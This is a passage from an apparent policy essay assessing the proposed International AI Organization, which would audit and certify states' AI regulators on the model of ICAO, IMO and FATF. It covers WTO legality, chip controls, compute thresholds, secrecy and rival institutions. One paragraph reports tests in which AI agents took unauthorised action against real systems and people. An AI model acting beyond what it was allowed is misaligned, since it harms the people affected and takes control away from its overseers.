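World Trade Organization (WTO) rules forbid arbitrary discrimination between countries and disguised protectionism. In an appendix, Trager and colleagues argue that the IAIO's restrictions would be lawful under these rules. They assume that existing trade agreements apply to AI, which they concede is debatable.

The agreements on goods and services allow restrictions that are necessary to protect life or health, with separate exceptions for a country's essential security interests. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade also permits requirements that serve safety or national security, and it favours those based on international standards. An IAIO would therefore help its members legally as well as technically, because a country that excluded Marenian AI under a shared standard could more easily show that it was not simply protecting its own companies.

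WTO judges may still ask whether a restriction is necessary. They consider four things:

1. how important the public interest behind the restriction is;
2. how much the restriction contributes to its aim;
3. how severely it restricts trade;
4. whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

The paper predicts that the risks of AI will easily satisfy the first point and justify fairly severe restrictions. It says the second and fourth depend on how governments design the controls, but that an effective regime would probably satisfy both.

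The fourth point looks the most difficult. An importing country could test the specific AI model the carmaker used instead of banning every product that involves Marenian AI. If tests can reliably show that a model is safe, it is hard to call a ban on all Marenian AI necessary. If dangerous models can pass the tests, the importer has better reason to insist on proper supervision during training. The case for the ban also depends on whether the exceptions cover how a producer makes something as well as the finished product. The paper says only that they arguably do.

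### What the design takes from the FATF and the FAA

The IAIO follows ICAO and the IMO in auditing regulators and helping weak ones. Its test of results draws on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to combat money laundering and which later took on terrorist financing.

The FATF sets out its standards in 40 Recommendations. Officials from other countries compare each member's laws and institutions with all 40, and they also judge its performance on 11 "immediate outcomes", such as whether the authorities actually confiscate criminals' money. A country with excellent laws can do badly on the outcomes if its prosecutors never use them. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO would probably judge AI regulators on a defined set of outcomes too. One might be whether the regulator discovers unlicensed training.

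The FATF publishes two lists of countries rather than issuing certificates. The "grey list" contains countries that have agreed to correct serious weaknesses under closer monitoring, and the "black list" contains countries that the FATF considers a high risk to the financial system. It asks governments to apply extra checks to black-listed countries and, in the worst cases, countermeasures. North Korea and Iran were already on the black list when Myanmar joined them in October 2022. South Africa entered the grey list in February 2023 and left it in October 2025 after a programme of reforms.

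Even the milder list, the grey list, can be expensive. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP. Grey-listed countries have real weaknesses that might deter investors anyway, so the estimate depends on how well the statistical model separates the effect of the listing from the effect of those weaknesses.

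When the FATF grey-lists a country, banks and investors become more cautious because they fear losses and penalties, even though the FATF does not tell banks to stop dealing with that country. AI has no obvious equivalent, since a customer who buys access to a model usually faces no penalty if the seller's regulator is weak. That may be why the IAIO proposal relies on import and export laws instead of publicity alone.

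The idea of adding national assessments to the international one comes from the FAA. A country with a leading AI industry might know about a danger but be unwilling to explain it to foreign officials, because the explanation would reveal how its companies build their models. It could then assess other countries' regulators itself. According to the IAIO proposal, such assessments would be controversial and could make the IAIO's certificate less valuable, since a state might earn it and still be shut out of a major market.

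The IAIO would normally leave the inspection of companies to national regulators, also for fear of leaks, because an international inspector at a leading laboratory could learn secrets about algorithms and training methods. The IAIO would still need some technical knowledge to write good standards. Under the proposal, it could copy the IAEA's precautions for handling intelligence, such as confidentiality agreements and limiting access to a few staff. It could also adopt a standard that a government recommended without fully explaining why, though other governments might be less willing to follow it.

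### Other proposals, 2023 to 2026

Three of the researchers who proposed the IAIO had also worked on a broader survey, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which describes four possible institutions: a scientific panel, a body that gives more countries access to advanced AI, a joint safety research project, and an Advanced AI Governance Organization. The survey cites ICAO, the IAEA and the FATF as precedents for the last of these, which would set standards, help governments apply them, and might also monitor compliance. It does not settle whether the organization would audit states or companies, or how to persuade countries to join. The IAIO's trade restrictions are one way to persuade them.

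Microsoft's *Global Governance: Goals and Lessons for AI* (2024) takes a more historical approach. It collects case studies by outside experts on ICAO, the IAEA and other international bodies, and draws lessons for future institutions, but it does not propose a scheme for certifying states.

Under the IAIO proposal, a global summit would begin the process, with agreement on the structure within six months. Three years later, political leaders were still asking for work on a much vaguer institution. On 21 September 2026, the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, in which the leaders of Finland, Norway and other countries urged UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. They also called for mandatory testing of models before release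 and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks, and asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

The call would have companies submit their models to tests, and might lead to an international body that sets standards. It does not mention certifying states or restricting trade with those that regulate badly. "Verification" could eventually include audits of governments, but it could equally mean checks on companies or data centres.

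The Finnish president's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries in its announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), including those of Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. By 25 September the number of countries had reached 26, without the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). If those two countries stayed outside an IAIO, its members would have to choose between restricting trade with the largest AI industries and giving up the scheme's central rule.

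Governments and leading AI companies made a further pledge in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). This again puts the main duty on the companies that build the models.

Martin and Kelly (2026) focus on the two absent powers, the United States and China. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* argues that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for both. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) argues that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Their argument for restraint rests on each country's own interest, while the IAIO would rely on the threat of losing a market.

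The proposal closest to an audit of states comes from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who also co-wrote the IAIO proposal, led its report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The report recommends joint tools for testing models and a United Nations platform that would set standards, have some power to oversee their implementation and gradually bind states through international conventions.

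The World Internet Conference proposes that the international community continuously assess how well each country takes part in AI governance and complies with its rules. A violation would damage the country's reputation. The conference cites the WTO's reviews of national trade policies and the IAEA's supervision as precedents, but it does not propose a certificate or make market access depend on the assessment.

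It also criticises export controls, saying they have failed to stop the spread of AI and have harmed international cooperation. Under the IAIO proposal, by contrast, certified states would consider withholding chips from uncertified ones. A Chinese government that shared the conference's view might accept international reviews of its regulator but reject the trade restrictions meant to back them up.

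## Where does the comparison with AI break down?

The aviation and shipping audits benefit from conditions that AI in 2026 only partly meets. Governments have agreed on detailed rules for both industries, and nearly every state has a regulator for auditors to visit. Aircraft and ships must arrive at airports and ports, where officials can turn them away, and most states need access to larger markets than their own. Trager and co-authors foresaw several of the gaps in AI when they proposed the IAIO, and suggested ways around them.

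### What an auditor could check today

An auditor needs rules to check and an official who is responsible for them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) looks for both in jurisdictions with no frontier model developer, including the EU, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. It covers laws, guidance, strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026 and records every provision on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents.

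Only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. The law required AI providers throughout the economy to assess risks only in the EU and South Korea. South Africa had no relevant provisions.

An auditor would have particular trouble with the rules on testing. Of 136 provisions, six were binding and 90 involved self-assessment. Most specified a kind of test but not what result would count as a failure, so an auditor could confirm that a company had tested its model but not that the model had passed. Eleven jurisdictions had a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's could act on its findings. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models that companies choose to submit and cannot require the companies to change them.

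Schwab and colleagues warn that having many provisions does not mean having strong rules. They also took some of their categories from the EU's AI Act, so the comparison favours the EU.

A second survey includes the United States and China. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) grades 24 countries on 22 indicators, based on researchers' answers to 130 yes-or-no questions about each country. Sixteen countries earned one of the top two grades for setting standards, but only six did for incident reporting and five for controlling how companies deploy AI. ICAO finds a similar gap between writing rules and using them.

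The grades depend heavily on how the researchers defined them. To get a top grade in deployment control, a government must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024, so a country with good powers but no occasion to use them would not get one. A voluntary certification scheme and published findings on specific systems can be enough for a top grade in independent verification. The researchers worked only from public documents and counted missing evidence as a "no", whereas ICAO does not score a state from a document review alone. The World Internet Conference warns against treating its results as a ranking.

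The lack of regulators does not refute the IAIO proposal, because leading countries would begin by setting up their own and helping others to follow. But most states have no frontier developer to regulate. ICAO marks questions about aircraft design "not applicable" for countries that build no aircraft. If the IAIO did the same, many states could earn certificates without ever having used their regulatory powers. The most important audits would be those of the United States and China.

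### No runway and no harbour

A foreign airliner has to land in a country to serve it, and the authorities there can refuse permission. An AI model can serve customers abroad over the internet from a data centre at home. Its developer can also publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download, copy and alter, which leaves the authorities no shipment to stop. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and say that export controls would have to evolve.

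An AI system can also cause harm before its developer sells it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. An agent with internet access can reach a computer abroad as easily as one at home. A ban on importing uncertified AI would not prevent such an accident, because the agent can cause harm in a country without being imported there.

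Trager and colleagues would put the checkpoint at the chips instead. Unlike a model, a chip can't simply be copied, and training a frontier model takes a great many chips. The chip register that the IAIO might keep could therefore show regulators where such training was possible.

This answer works well for training but less well for use after training, because running a model takes far less computing power than creating it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI while people are using it. Fifteen rely on technology that large commercial providers already use. None would be adequate against a technically capable state running the model itself. People who retrain an open model can remove its built-in safeguards, and a cloud company's controls no longer help once the model runs on someone's own hardware.

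### Who could shut out the United States or China?

Thailand and Mexico improved their oversight partly because their airlines wanted to fly to larger markets. The companies that build frontier AI are mostly in the United States and China, which are very large markets themselves. A country that enforced the rules by turning away AI from either one could easily suffer more than the country that broke them. It can usually replace a Thai airline with other carriers, but without American AI, its businesses would lose some of the best models available, and without Chinese AI as well, they would have very few frontier models left.

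Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power. Some governments might use the IAIO's monitoring to learn what a rival's companies can do. Trager and colleagues also see some common ground, since no great power wants a global catastrophe or wants small groups to be able to threaten it using openly released models.

The EU is the obvious candidate for leverage over foreign developers, because it is a large market without a frontier developer of its own. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about how much leverage it has. Christoph (2026) argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more documentation, which costs little compared with building the model. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the EU's code of practice calls for safety measures in the model itself, and that companies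 will apply these worldwide because separate versions would be expensive. Anton Leicht doubts that the EU can enforce its rules against frontier developers at all, given the political resistance and repeated delays.

If Christoph is right, a certificate based mainly on paperwork would do little for people outside the certified countries. To influence models everywhere, an IAIO would have to set standards for the models themselves.

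Strategic rivalry weakens the incentive further. Export-control groups often decide on geopolitical grounds who may buy a technology, so a certified state might still be refused AI chips. Suppose certification costs a state $1 billion and access to chips is worth $10 billion. If certification gives it a 90 per cent chance of access, it gains $8 billion on average. If the chance is only 5 per cent because its rivals would probably refuse to sell anyway, it loses $0.5 billion on average. Russia had a similar reason not to reform its aviation oversight while sanctions kept its airlines out.

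Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group of willing states. Allies could agree faster and would trust each other with more sensitive information. Such a club might also encourage other countries to negotiate a broader agreement. But countries left out of the early decisions might not accept the standards as legitimate.

The history of nuclear weapons gives some reason for caution about clubs of advanced states, which Hatz (2025) warns can widen global divisions. Hatz's review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, covers 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. One of them, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), resembles the IAIO plan: members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and restrict exports of essential inputs to non-members.

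The Baruch Plan of 1946 was an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. According to Boudreaux and co-authors (2025), the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They argue that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

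China could see an American-led AI club much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. A club with neither the United States nor China would have few frontier developers to regulate. It might still have some influence through chips, because their supply chain runs through several countries.

### Standards that age between audits

In the IMO's next cycle, a state may wait nine years between audits. AI standards could become obsolete much faster. Suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. If a model took 10^24 operations to train at the time of one audit, matching its capability nine years later would take about 5 × 10^19, or one 20,000th as many.

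Lowering the threshold regularly would not solve the whole problem, because a model can become more capable after training if it produces many answers and picks the best, or reasons for longer before it responds. Ansari gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 operations of training in one design but perhaps only 10^24 in another that does more computing when people use it. The IAIO proposal's illustrative threshold is "more than 10^24", so the second model could escape the licence requirement. The EU's threshold of 10^25 also counts only training. Ansari still considers thresholds useful for a first screening, provided that regulators also monitor models in use.

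Trager and colleagues expect the IAIO to revise its thresholds, and suggest that a private body or a public-private partnership might do this faster than a treaty organisation. National parliaments could leave the details to a specialised agency instead of passing a new law for each revision. Trager and colleagues also point out that 52 governments negotiated the Chicago Convention in about a month in 1944.

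ICAO did not start its audit programme until 1999, however, and rapid revision of standards makes auditing harder. Every time the IAIO changed a standard, regulators would need time to adopt it and train their staff. Without a grace period, a competent regulator could lose its certificate for being a few months behind, but a long grace period could let companies release several generations of models under outdated rules.

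### One weak member

After 25 years of ICAO audits, the average state still satisfies under 70 per cent of the applicable questions. International aviation copes with this partly because the damage from any one crash is limited. Other countries can also protect themselves from a badly supervised airline by banning it from their airspace. They could not protect themselves in the same way from a pathogen designed with a badly supervised AI model.

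Good oversight can reduce the total risk even if some states lack it. Imagine twenty states that each have an independent 1 per cent chance per year of allowing an AI catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 18 per cent. If nineteen of the states cut their own risk to 0.1 per cent and the last does nothing, the total falls to about 3 per cent.

The improvement is much smaller if reckless developers move to the last state. If that raises the state's risk to 10 per cent, the total is about 12 per cent. Shipowners already switch to more lenient flags, and an AI company might do the same if it could take its staff and models along and get enough chips there.

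Under the IAIO proposal, certified states could counter this by refusing to export chips to the lax state and by copying the "no undercut" rule of existing export-control groups, which stops a buyer from shopping around for a more willing seller. The IAIO would also certify only states in full compliance.

That second defence may be hard to maintain. If AI regulators are about as good as aviation regulators, requiring full compliance would exclude much of the world. The IAIO would then face pressure to relax its judgements, particularly if each refusal required its members to give up trade. The IMO's seafarer-training list shows how a certificate can lose its meaning as more countries obtain it.

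### What may an auditor see?

An auditor of an AI regulator might come across training methods that would help another country build a dangerous model, whereas an ICAO auditor reading a regulator's inspection records learns little that could be misused. Trager and colleagues write that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to discover nuclear secrets.

One example is an advance that makes computing ten times more efficient. The IAIO would need to know about it, because a threshold of 10^24 operations should then fall to 10^23. But the developer's government might fear that telling the IAIO would also inform its rivals.

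Trager and colleagues would use national regulators as a "firewall" between companies and the international body. A regulator could estimate how efficient a company's methods were from the computing a model used and its test scores, then report the estimate without describing the methods. Some standards involve few secrets, such as a test of whether a model will explain how to carry out a terrorist attack.

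The firewall would make the audit less reliable. ICAO auditors check in person whether inspectors do their job. If an IAIO auditor could read a regulator's procedures but not its assessment of a particular model, the auditor could confirm that the assessment existed but couldn't judge its quality. The countries with the most advanced laboratories would probably have the most to keep secret.

Trust between governments would help, but it is scarce where it is most needed. Hatz describes a study by Ding (2024) of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. It found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. The World Internet Conference suggests exploring technical solutions, such as chips that can prove what software they ran and audits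 that keep the underlying data private.

### Several institutions instead of one

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick doubt that any single body could govern AI. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they predict a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in overall charge. Climate policy already works this way, with separate treaties, scientific bodies, development banks and funds.

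They see three advantages in using several institutions. Different institutions can work on different problems at the same time, such as scientific assessment and military AI. Each can have the members that suit its task, so a small group of allies can handle work that a worldwide body cannot. And governments can begin with non-binding agreements instead of waiting years for a treaty. Varying the membership would also ease the problem of secrecy, because countries could share warnings about incidents widely and discuss training methods only with allies. The IAIO could fit into such an arrangement, since the proposal for it also combines a basic global standard with stricter ones among like-minded states.

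AI governance has since moved in the direction Klein and Patrick expected. In July 2026, a UN scientific panel published its preliminary report on AI, and 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the World Internet Conference. Members of a separate international network test models together.

Klein and Patrick also warn that, with nobody in charge, institutions may duplicate each other's work or leave gaps. Dissatisfied countries can turn to a friendlier institution or create a rival one, which Klein and Patrick consider especially likely between adversaries such as the United States and China.

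Rival institutions would be a particular problem for certification, because a state that failed one body's audit could try another's, and every importing country would have to decide which certificate to believe. The United States and the EU sometimes reach different verdicts on a country's airlines, but they both start from ICAO's standards. AI certificates from different bodies would be comparable only if those bodies also shared at least a starting set of standards.

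### The evidence cited for the model

Trager and colleagues argue that the success of existing regimes makes a similar one for AI more credible. They note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. But ICAO began its audit programme only in 1999, so 55 of those 75 years passed without it. The accident comparison also rests on just two years, the first of them in wartime. It may support international cooperation on aviation safety in general, but it is very little evidence about the effect of auditing governments.

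Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with the FATF's 40 Recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. That figure mainly reflects countries' laws and institutions, which the FATF judges separately from results. Compliance could therefore rise without much change in money laundering, and Trager and colleagues caution that trends in money laundering are hard to assess.

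Their account of the IMO makes its audits sound more powerful than they are. They write that ports may refuse or detain ships from a state that falls short of key IMO standards, with "serious and far reaching" economic consequences. Their source is an IMO FAQ on maritime security, not a document about the audit scheme. Port inspectors can detain a dangerous ship regardless of its flag state's audit result.

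A 2022 study of international treaties by Steven Hoffman and co-authors gives the proposal better support. According to Trager and colleagues, it found that agreements with enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. The IAIO's import and export restrictions are such provisions. But the provisions may not be what makes these agreements succeed, because governments may accept them mainly in agreements they already intend to keep.
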